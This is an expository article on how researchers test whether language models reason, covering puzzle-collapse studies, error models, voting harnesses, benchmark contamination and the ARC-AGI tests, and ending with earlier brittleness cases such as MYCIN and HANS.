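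Some critics blamed the collapse on the randomness with which models choose their words. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by rerunning R1 at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable next token. The model then collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than with random choice, where it still solved 18% of puzzles that size. In Blocks World it collapsed at four blocks rather than at 30. So randomness didn't cause the collapse, but slips still could have, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

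### When errors are linked

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, confirm that the formula for independent errors fits poorly, and derive a better one. They start from attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh earlier parts of the text when it chooses the next token. In a long repetitive task, the model should attend to only a few relevant symbols at each step. In practice it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones, and these small deviations add up over the text until they produce a wrong token. The errors are linked because the model uses the same slightly faulty settings at every step.

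Their formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The symbols γ and Γ stand for the incomplete and complete gamma functions, two standard functions in mathematics. When q = 2, the formula becomes much simpler:

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The next table compares this simple case with independent errors. Both curves pass through 50% at the same task length. Each row doubles that length, which is roughly the effect of adding one disk.

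| Length, relative to the 50% point | Independent errors | Linked errors (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 84% | over 99.9% |
| half | 71% | 94% |
| equal | 50% | 50% |
| double | 25% | 16% |
| four times | 6% | 4% |

With linked errors, accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then drops faster, from 94% to 16% as about two disks are added. This pattern is closer to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results.

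Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. Their Tower of Hanoi always had ten disks, and they varied only how many of the opening moves the model had to write. They labelled the disks in random order to make a memorised solution useless, and gave the model a rule that determines which disk to move at each step. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the formula fitted the decline. They conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated small errors and is not a failure of reasoning.

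The design supports the first half of that conclusion well. The puzzle and the rule stayed the same, so the models can't have failed because a taller tower was harder to understand. The good fit is weaker evidence about attention, since many mechanisms could produce a similar curve. The researchers found that another assumption about how errors accumulate fitted about equally well. A multiplication experiment gives more direct support. The researchers had the model label each digit with its place in the number, which should help it attend to the right digits. With these labels, the smaller Gemini model did better than the larger one did without them.

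The formula failed completely for plain addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow a single digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted again. An erratic curve may therefore be a sign that a model is changing methods, which a smooth collapse is not.

### Checking each move separately

If slips cause the collapse, catching them should postpone it. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) split the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping into single moves. The model saw the solution method and the current position, but none of the earlier moves, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. This generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once, or for as many moves as the model could manage before a fresh start.

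A model can also vote on each move. MAKER, a system that Meyerson and colleagues presented in 2025, asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is a fixed number of votes ahead, and discards suspicious-looking responses. Pushkin and Abbé call it a major breakthrough on the Tower of Hanoi. Voting is powerful because the votes of a mostly reliable model quickly outnumber its slips. If only two answers compete, the votes are independent and the model is right with probability p, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

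1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose a model gets 92% of moves right. Without voting, it would have about an 8% chance of solving a five-disk tower. If the winning answer must be seven votes ahead, the error rate per move drops to about four in 100 million, and the model would have a 96% chance of solving a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves. The software around a model can therefore determine whether it collapses at five disks or succeeds at 20, even though its understanding of the puzzle is the same.

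Voting fails on moves that the model usually gets wrong. If it gets a move right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes produces the right answer in 23% of cases, and requiring a lead of five does so in only 12%. Pushkin and Abbé found that this happens in Checker Jumping. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each move wrong at most 8% of the time. In Checker Jumping it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces of each colour it got some moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had such moves at 15 pieces. The difficult moves mostly differed between models, so they are not simply the hardest moves in the puzzle.

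The researchers' own method, LEAD, takes several votes on the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system counts votes from these longer sequences. A bad move often causes problems a few steps later, so looking ahead gives the model a chance to detect the mistake. With 11 pieces of each colour, o4-mini solved 14% of puzzles one move at a time, 76% with voting and 100% with LEAD. With 12, the figures were 0%, 16% and 56%.

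These results show two kinds of collapse that look the same on a graph of accuracy. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model can make every move but makes occasional errors, which repetition corrects. In Checker Jumping, it consistently gets certain positions wrong even when given the method, so Shojaee and colleagues seem right to describe a weakness in following explicit steps there. An evaluator can tell the two kinds apart by measuring the error rate of each move separately.

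### Newer models on newer ladders

The models in the Apple study were old by late 2026, and newer ones can solve harder versions of its puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles with at least five levels of difficulty each. Three of the puzzles came from the Apple study. The others were Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring, water jugs, logic formulas and sums in which letters stand for digits.

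Every model eventually failed on most of the puzzles, and no model was best at all of them. At level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. GPT-5 Pro's accuracy had collapsed by then, but it solved the logic formulas up to level 6, while most of the others failed from level 3 onward. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only one to solve level 6 of Rubik's Cube. The researchers chose the levels to be about equally demanding across puzzles, but these results show that such matching is rough.

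Some of the reported abruptness comes from how this study measured it. The study defines the collapse threshold as the level at which accuracy falls most steeply. Every declining curve has a steepest point, so this definition gives a threshold even when accuracy falls gradually. The study also marks an attempt as a "collapse" if the answer is incomplete or the checking program can't read it. GPT-5 Pro's collapse at level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi could therefore mean that the model stopped writing before it finished, which is the problem Lawsen raised about the original study.

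The checking program for Checker Jumping has a flaw that may have let some illegal solutions pass. It requires only that a jumping piece pass over an occupied space, while the rules require the piece being jumped to be the other colour.

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test with more recent models, found a smoother decline. Its questions are about Petri nets, which are diagrams engineers use to model systems with many parts working at once. A net has places that hold counters, and transitions that take counters from some places and put counters into others. A typical question is how few transitions it takes to collect a given number of counters in one place. Others are whether the system can ever get stuck, or whether the number of counters can grow forever. The benchmark has 1,600 questions at each of three levels, and random guessing would score about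 25%.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | extra high | 96.4 | 90.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium | 82.7 | 52.5 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | extra high | 92.7 | 83.8 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | medium | 84.3 | 70.0 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | high | 96.8 | 74.5 | 41.3 |

At medium effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored little better than chance on the hard questions. Someone who tested it only at that setting might have reported a collapse in accuracy, but it got 77.8% right when it could reason for longer. This gap is an effect of elicitation, and it was much smaller for Claude Opus 5. The easy questions would not have revealed these differences. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored almost the same on the easy questions but were 36 points apart on the hard ones.

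The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort on a finer ladder, with 50 questions at each combination of settings, and its accuracy mostly fell smoothly as the nets became more complex. When they described the nets in JSON, a more explicit data format, instead of a compact list of connections, four models' average accuracy on a sample of the hard questions rose from 29.9% to 36.0%. The level at which a model fails therefore depends partly on how the problem is presented.

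### Does genuine reasoning have to fail gradually?

Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that follows an algorithm should get gradually worse as the problem grows, while one that matches familiar patterns should fail abruptly. They base their interpretation on this premise, which many readers of the Apple study probably shared. They also expect a reasoning model to keep its intermediate steps consistent and to do well across different puzzles.

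The first part of the premise conflicts with a formula in their own paper. They estimate the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi as the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps, and note that this leads to a sharp collapse. Even a careful person writing out the moves by hand would almost certainly make a mistake if the tower were tall enough, but that wouldn't show that the person had solved the smaller towers by matching patterns.

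An exact algorithm can fail even more abruptly when it reaches a fixed limit. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds correctly until the answer needs a ninth digit, and then it fails every time, so its accuracy drops from 100% to zero in one step.

A gradual decline doesn't prove reasoning either. If a model had only memorised solutions from its training text, and that text contained many small puzzles and progressively fewer large ones, its accuracy would also fall slowly as puzzles got larger. The smooth curves on PetriBench therefore don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol uses a kind of reasoning on Petri nets that earlier models did not use on disk puzzles.

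The models' reasoning gets shorter near the collapse, which is more informative than the shape of the accuracy curve. If a model used the same method at every tower height, its reasoning should get longer as the number of moves grows. Readers of Lawsen's comment noticed that, on tall towers, the models skipped the intermediate positions in their reasoning and went straight to the final list of moves. Skipping these positions gives a model less chance to catch a mistake, so its error rate per move may rise, as Claude's apparently did between five and ten disks.

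Researchers still disagree about why the reasoning gets shorter. Shojaee and colleagues see a basic limit on how much effort the models can usefully apply, while Lawsen thinks the models misjudge how much room they have. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that a model uses fewer tokens on a problem it has implicitly judged to be out of reach. They found the same fall in tokens per request when they asked for only a few moves at a time, which counts against Lawsen's explanation because none of those answers was long. In their experiment with two copies of the model, however, the amount of text stayed high even on towers the pair could not solve. So the shortening depends at least partly on the setup, and a model can fail just as completely without it.

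## Fresh test data and unfamiliar conditions

The Tower of Hanoi appears many times in language models' training text, so taller towers test how far a model can extend a familiar skill, not how it handles an unfamiliar task. An evaluator who doubts that a model can add could try several kinds of new problems. New two-digit sums, written by the same method as the old ones, show whether the score depended on the particular sums used. Sums from an exam held after the model's training data ends reduce the chance that it has already seen the answers. Sums in base 9 test whether the model can add under different rules.

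### New photographs for an old test

For years, image researchers compared classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs and kept the designs that scored best. Choosing designs this way can fit them to the test photographs even if nobody trains on those photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and following the original procedure as closely as they could. Paid workers judged whether each photograph showed its class, and the researchers used the share who said yes to match the new images to the old ones.

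Every model did worse on the new images, but each extra point on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. If the models had become fitted to the old images, the later, higher-scoring designs should have gained less on the new test than on the old.

Harder items produce this pattern without memorisation. In the item response formula with a = 1, suppose the old items have difficulty 0 and the new ones 0.6.

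| Ability of model | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 80.2 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 91.7 | 3.6 |

All three models drop and keep their order, and the gap between the weakest and the strongest is larger on the new test.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the new photographs were harder because of how they had been matched to the old ones. Suppose that six in ten people would say a blurred photograph shows a teapot. If ten workers vote on it, it will get eight or more votes about 17% of the time. If the pool of candidates contains many such photographs, a set chosen for high vote counts will include a good number that scored high by chance. The old photographs had already passed an earlier selection, so their counts depended less on chance. After the researchers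 corrected for this, 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from a mismatch in difficulty, even though the team that collected the new photographs had taken great care to avoid one.

### Accuracy above the line

Harder items lower every model's score, so one model's drop means little until we know how much others with the same original score dropped. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, using photographs, satellite images and wildlife-camera images, among other data. Most models lay close to a straight line when the axes were stretched near 0% and 100%. The relation was weaker in some cases, such as tissue images from different hospitals and certain artificial image corruptions.

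Effective robustness is a model's distance above that line:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − accuracy the line predicts from the old data.

For example, OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 model that learned from captioned web images, scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test, the same as ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both scored lower on the new photographs, ResNet-101 at 64.3% and CLIP at 70.1%. If ResNet-101 lies on the line, this 5.8-point gap is CLIP's effective robustness.

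Some of that advantage may come from using ImageNet accuracy as the starting point. CLIP did not train on ImageNet's training images, so it could not learn their quirks. Its score of 76.2% may therefore understate how well it recognises objects compared with a network that did train on them.

### A new set of school problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes a similar effort for GSM8K, the set of school word problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Researchers at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, created GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The researchers matched the new problems to the originals on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved them.

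Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The leading models' results are only weak evidence that GSM1k is no harder than GSM8K, because these models were near the top of the scale, where the same increase in difficulty lowers scores by far fewer points (3.6 against 13.2 in the table above).

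The researchers also measured how likely each model was to generate the original GSM8K items. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger gaps, which makes memorisation a more plausible explanation than difficulty alone. But the squared rank correlation was only 0.36, which leaves most of the differences between models unexplained.

### Before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorised a problem first published after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Evaluators therefore compare its accuracy on problems published before and after the cutoff. If the later problems are just as difficult, lower accuracy on them suggests that the model had seen some of the earlier ones or their answers.

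The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is useful for testing models on fresh problems because it has new ones every year and people sit it too. Models from early 2025 mostly did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while human candidates did better, so harder problems are unlikely to explain the models' lower scores. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on competitions soon after they take place, likewise found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024.

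The comparison is still imprecise for a single model because the exam has only 30 problems a year. If a model's true success rate is 80% in both years, its two scores can easily differ by as much as 20 points. A late exam date also doesn't guarantee that the problems are new, since people found very similar versions of some 2025 problems on older web pages.

An evaluator can better separate difficulty from memory by comparing two models with different training cutoffs. Suppose one model's training data ends in June 2024 and another's in January 2025, and both do worse on problems published in autumn 2024 than on older ones. The second model could have seen the autumn problems, so they are probably harder. If only the first model does worse, the better explanation is that it had memorized older problems.

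### When rewriting removes the decline

How evaluators turn a source into questions can also determine whether a decline appears. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) used o4-mini to write 1,643 multi-step questions from theorems in mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. It tested eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that accuracy rose by 2.2 points on average after the cutoffs.

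The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same kind of source by removing important terms from the papers' abstracts. In a test on 400 of the papers, graded by a language model, three of the models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. On a related collection, three older models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower.

Rewriting had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated problems from programming contests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear decline on the original problems, but showed no clear decline after o4-mini reworded them without changing their solutions. Rewording had less effect on multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia, where GPT-4o-mini's decline shrank only from 7.6 points to 5.0. A model can work out an algorithm it has never seen, but rewording a question won't help it work out who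 won an election held after its training ended.

To see whether the models were drawing on the papers, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers from that data and applied influence functions, which estimate which training documents most affected an answer. In a sample of 10,000 documents, the source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and for 17.5% of the questions a language model had written.

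The researchers stress that contamination can be present without a decline, as the 40 papers show, since OLMo 2 had trained on all of them. This is partly reassuring for capability claims, because if a model has read a paper and the reading does not help it with a multi-step question, its score on that question isn't inflated. The cutoff test measures the advantage a model gets from memory, and rewriting seems to remove much of that advantage. Evaluators should therefore keep the original wording when they want to detect leaked items, but they have reason to change it when they want to measure ability.

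Edits made by people can also have this effect. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested eight open models on passages that human editors had changed over time but that still contained everything needed to answer the question. It grouped the passages by similarity to what the models had seen in training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy fell by over 30% from the most similar group to the least similar. The less similar passages may also differ in other ways, such as length or clarity, so familiarity may not explain the whole fall.

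### Leaked bugs and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI coding, shows how contamination and faulty items can interact. Its 500 problems are real bugs from public software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its repair. The original repairs are public, like the rest of the projects' code.

OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training and could reproduce details of the original fixes or descriptions. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them.

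The auditors picked those 138 problems because models failed them, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved every other problem would score about 84%. Differences of a few points between models near that score could have little to do with programming skill.

Contamination might help a model pass faulty tests. For example, a hidden test might require a function to have a particular name that the problem description never mentions. A good programmer would fail that test, but a model that remembered the original repair could pass it. Differences among the highest scores could therefore reflect better memory. Writing new problems would prevent models from relying on leaked answers, but somebody would still have to check that the new tests accept every correct repair.

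### Addition in base 9

A model can still rely on methods it practised in training when it takes a date-based test. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules so that the usual method gives wrong answers. In base 10, 35 + 48 = 83. In base 9, where digits carry at nine, the answer is 84. A model that answers 83 in base 9 has fallen back on the base 10 rules. Pairs such as 32 + 14 can't reveal this, because nothing carries and the answer is 46 in both bases.

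The researchers built 11 such tasks. In one, the knights and bishops in chess swap starting squares. In another, a programming language counts positions in a list from one instead of zero. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the new rule, such as which number follows 28 in base 9 (30). GPT-4 and the other models of the time usually did much better under the normal rules. In arithmetic, they did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11.

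That last comparison is the strongest evidence that practice mattered, since base 9 is no harder in principle than base 8. The results are weaker evidence that the models could not reason about numbers at all, because people who can add are also slower and make more mistakes in base 9.

Reasoning models have narrowed the gap. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 improved most on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. It still did better when the correct answer was likely text. Current models can write out each carry before answering, and the base-9 test has been public for three years, so a high score on it today would be weak evidence that a model can apply unfamiliar rules.

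### ARC-AGI and tasks with a new rule each time

The ARC-AGI tests avoid this problem by giving each task its own rule. Each task in ARC-AGI-1, which dates from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one task. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, describes both versions in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

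Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Scores rose faster on each later version. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 got 3.0% in the spring of 2025. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4%.

Not all of these gains are evidence that models can cope with new rules. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC tasks use this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The foundation concludes that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. A developer could also have a model generate millions of similar tasks, check the solutions with a program and train on the results. Few rules in a private test would then be new to the trained model.

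### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but isn't told the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine mechanics from the earlier ones. The 25 public games are deliberately easier than the 110 private ones and cover only some of their mechanics, so practising on them should help less than it did with the earlier tests.

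The score depends on how many actions a player uses. If a typical human solver needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, then

level score = (h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. The official test stops a model at five times the human count, so one that barely clears the first level and no other gets 1/25 of 1/15, or 0.27%, for the game.

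Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%. It could have earned this by slowly clearing only the opening level of many games, so the score does not mean that it completed one game in 200.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The foundation contrasts such scores with its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. It made the same claim for ARC-AGI-2, which it tested on over 400 people. At least two people had to solve each task, but the average test-taker scored 60%.

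On ARC-AGI-1, too, a group of people could solve far more tasks than its average member. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study of 1,729 online workers, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. For 99% of those tasks, at least one of the ten workers assigned to the task solved it.

ARC-AGI-3 uses a similar rule. About ten members of the public tried each game once, without preparation, and the foundation kept a game if at least two completed it. With ten testers, a game that only one person in ten could complete would still have about a one in four chance of passing.

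ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players completed one of the public games, but only 2 of 14 completed another and 2 of 12 a third. Across all 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The private games are harder, so the share there is probably lower. "100%" therefore describes what a panel of about ten people can do between them. This is a fair standard for judging whether a game is solvable, but a poor comparison for a single model's score.

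OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers a closer comparison, estimating from the public game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. This is higher than 42% partly because unfinished games earn some credit. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human figure, but the foundation's own table supports the same conclusion.

### Failures that came partly from forgetting

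In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the private games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why, the foundation used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning in 160 recorded runs with a written strategy for each game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 mistook one game, which depended on combinations of keys, for the arcade classic Breakout. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game on the false theory that clicking teleported its character, then kept clicking in the second level, where this no longer worked.

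These mistakes look like GPT-4's in base 9, with familiar rules applied where they don't belong. But the foundation also found that GPT-5.5 often had the right idea and failed to act on it. OpenAI's engineers later found a simpler cause for at least some of this. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

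OpenAI reran the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and two settings from its own products. Retained reasoning kept the model's earlier thoughts, and compaction summarised a long history instead of cutting it off, as the official harness did. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. The new score was still about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

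The foundation replied that it uses standard settings to compare providers fairly, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 had just scored 30.16% on the official test, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%.

### One model with 62.7% and 99.9%

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the new Provider Adapter harness, it keeps its hidden reasoning between actions and can compact a long history. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the scores on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test models through their public interfaces.

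| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The model did better with the adapter at its lowest effort setting than without the adapter at its highest. It also cost less, since it didn't have to work out each game again. In the Standard harness, more effort mostly raised the score, perhaps because a model that thinks longer can recover more of what it has lost or write better notes.

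TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses. Many reports compared the two figures as if the newer model had improved by 92 points, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With retained reasoning, it rose from 38.3% to somewhere near 99%, although the 38.3% is for the easier public games. Astra did much better than its predecessor in both comparisons.

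The Standard score is safer for ranking models from different companies, but the adapter score seems to be better evidence that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. People keep their thoughts from one move to the next, and they would also do worse if they had to forget everything except a few notes after each action. The foundation partly disagrees because it believes a future general intelligence should manage under the Standard conditions.

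Astra's record scores would be less convincing if the adapter contained hints about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites critics who attribute the scores to heavy prompt optimisation, but the foundation says the adapter only preserves the model's own reasoning and manages its history. Memory is useful in nearly all the games, whereas advice written for particular games helps with similar ones. Researchers at Duke built a harness containing strategies for a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

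Astra was also efficient. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human solver on 96% of levels. This is a demanding standard because the median excludes people who didn't complete the level. But the foundation does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### How new the games still are

Scores near the maximum soon became common among the largest models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these figures from October and November 2026.

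| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.82 |

Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, nearly matched the leaders on the original grid puzzles but scored almost nothing on the games. Its 96.5% on the puzzles was a very poor measure of how well it handles new rules. The harness may explain some of the gap, because scores close to 100% look more like Astra's adapter results than its Standard ones, and the smaller models may not have had the same help with memory.

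GPT-6.2's score of 100% is harder to interpret. The private games are still secret and their mechanics differ from those of the public ones, so simple memorisation is unlikely. But by then the format had been public for about sixteen months, counting from a preview with three public games in July 2025, and people and programs had played over a million games in it. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of imitations, as the foundation suspects happened with the grid puzzles. The model would then already have learned to test each action, look for a goal and expect the next level to add a twist. Games with random events or no fixed end would make some of that preparation less useful.

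## How today's failures compare with earlier brittleness

Researchers were using altered tasks to expose failures in AI systems long before they had language models to test. Critics often cite those older cases as proof that AI has always been brittle, while defenders often describe them as problems the field has outgrown. The cases differ a good deal in what went wrong and how well the fixes worked.

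### A medical program with no concept of death

In the 1970s, a team at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists). Its several hundred rules covered serious bacterial infections, including meningitis. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who or what had proposed them. They accepted MYCIN's treatments in 52 of 80 verdicts (65%) and those of the best-rated Stanford specialist in 50 of 80 (62.5%), so MYCIN did about as well as an expert on this disease.

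John McCarthy showed how narrow that result was in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would probably be dead. MYCIN had rules about organisms, tests and antibiotics, but no representation of death. McCarthy didn't conclude that MYCIN was useless, since a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. He objected that such programs are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind, and usually can't recognise their own limits.

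In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. He and his colleagues presented it as a cure for brittleness, and over the following decades they entered millions of facts and rules by hand. Meanwhile, most of the field turned to systems that learn from examples, which had a different weakness.

### Right answers from the wrong clues

A system that learns from examples can pick up any clue that accompanies the right answer in its training data, even one unrelated to the task. By 2017, programs were approaching human scores on SQuAD, a test with questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway.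 The added sentence said that a quarterback called Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a leading program changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

The average score of 16 published programs fell from 75% to 36%. Human scores also fell, by about 13 points, partly because the researchers tried several added sentences per question and counted the worst result. When they tried only one added sentence per question, people lost only about 3 points, while the programs still lost far more.

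Jia and Liang then retrained one program on paragraphs with added sentences. Its score on the altered test rose from about 35% to 70%, but it scored 39% when they put the extra sentence at the start of the paragraph and drew on a different list of fake answers. The program had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence. Researchers responded with a harder test, SQuAD 2.0 (2018), which added over 50,000 questions that look answerable but aren't. A program that scored 86% on the old version got 66% on the new one.

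*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test designed to expose a shortcut that programs can use when judging whether one sentence follows from another. In ordinary test sets, a second sentence made up of words from the first usually does follow, so a program can do well just by looking for shared words. HANS includes pairs where this fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor." BERT, Google's leading language-processing network at the time, got about 84% on the ordinary test. On most of the HANS pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow, it was right less than 10% of the time, compared with the 50% it would get by guessing.

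Adding similar sentences to the training data helped, even with some sentence types that the extra examples left out. In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data, changing only the random settings. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66%, so nobody could have used the ordinary scores to tell which copies had learned the shortcut.

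### Cows on beaches and invisible noise

Image classifiers relied on shortcuts too. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed that a commercial system identified cows in alpine pastures but missed them on beaches. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. For up to 87.5% of the images a classifier had got right, the researchers could find a background that made it fail. However, classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary images depended less on the background, so general progress was already reducing this weakness.

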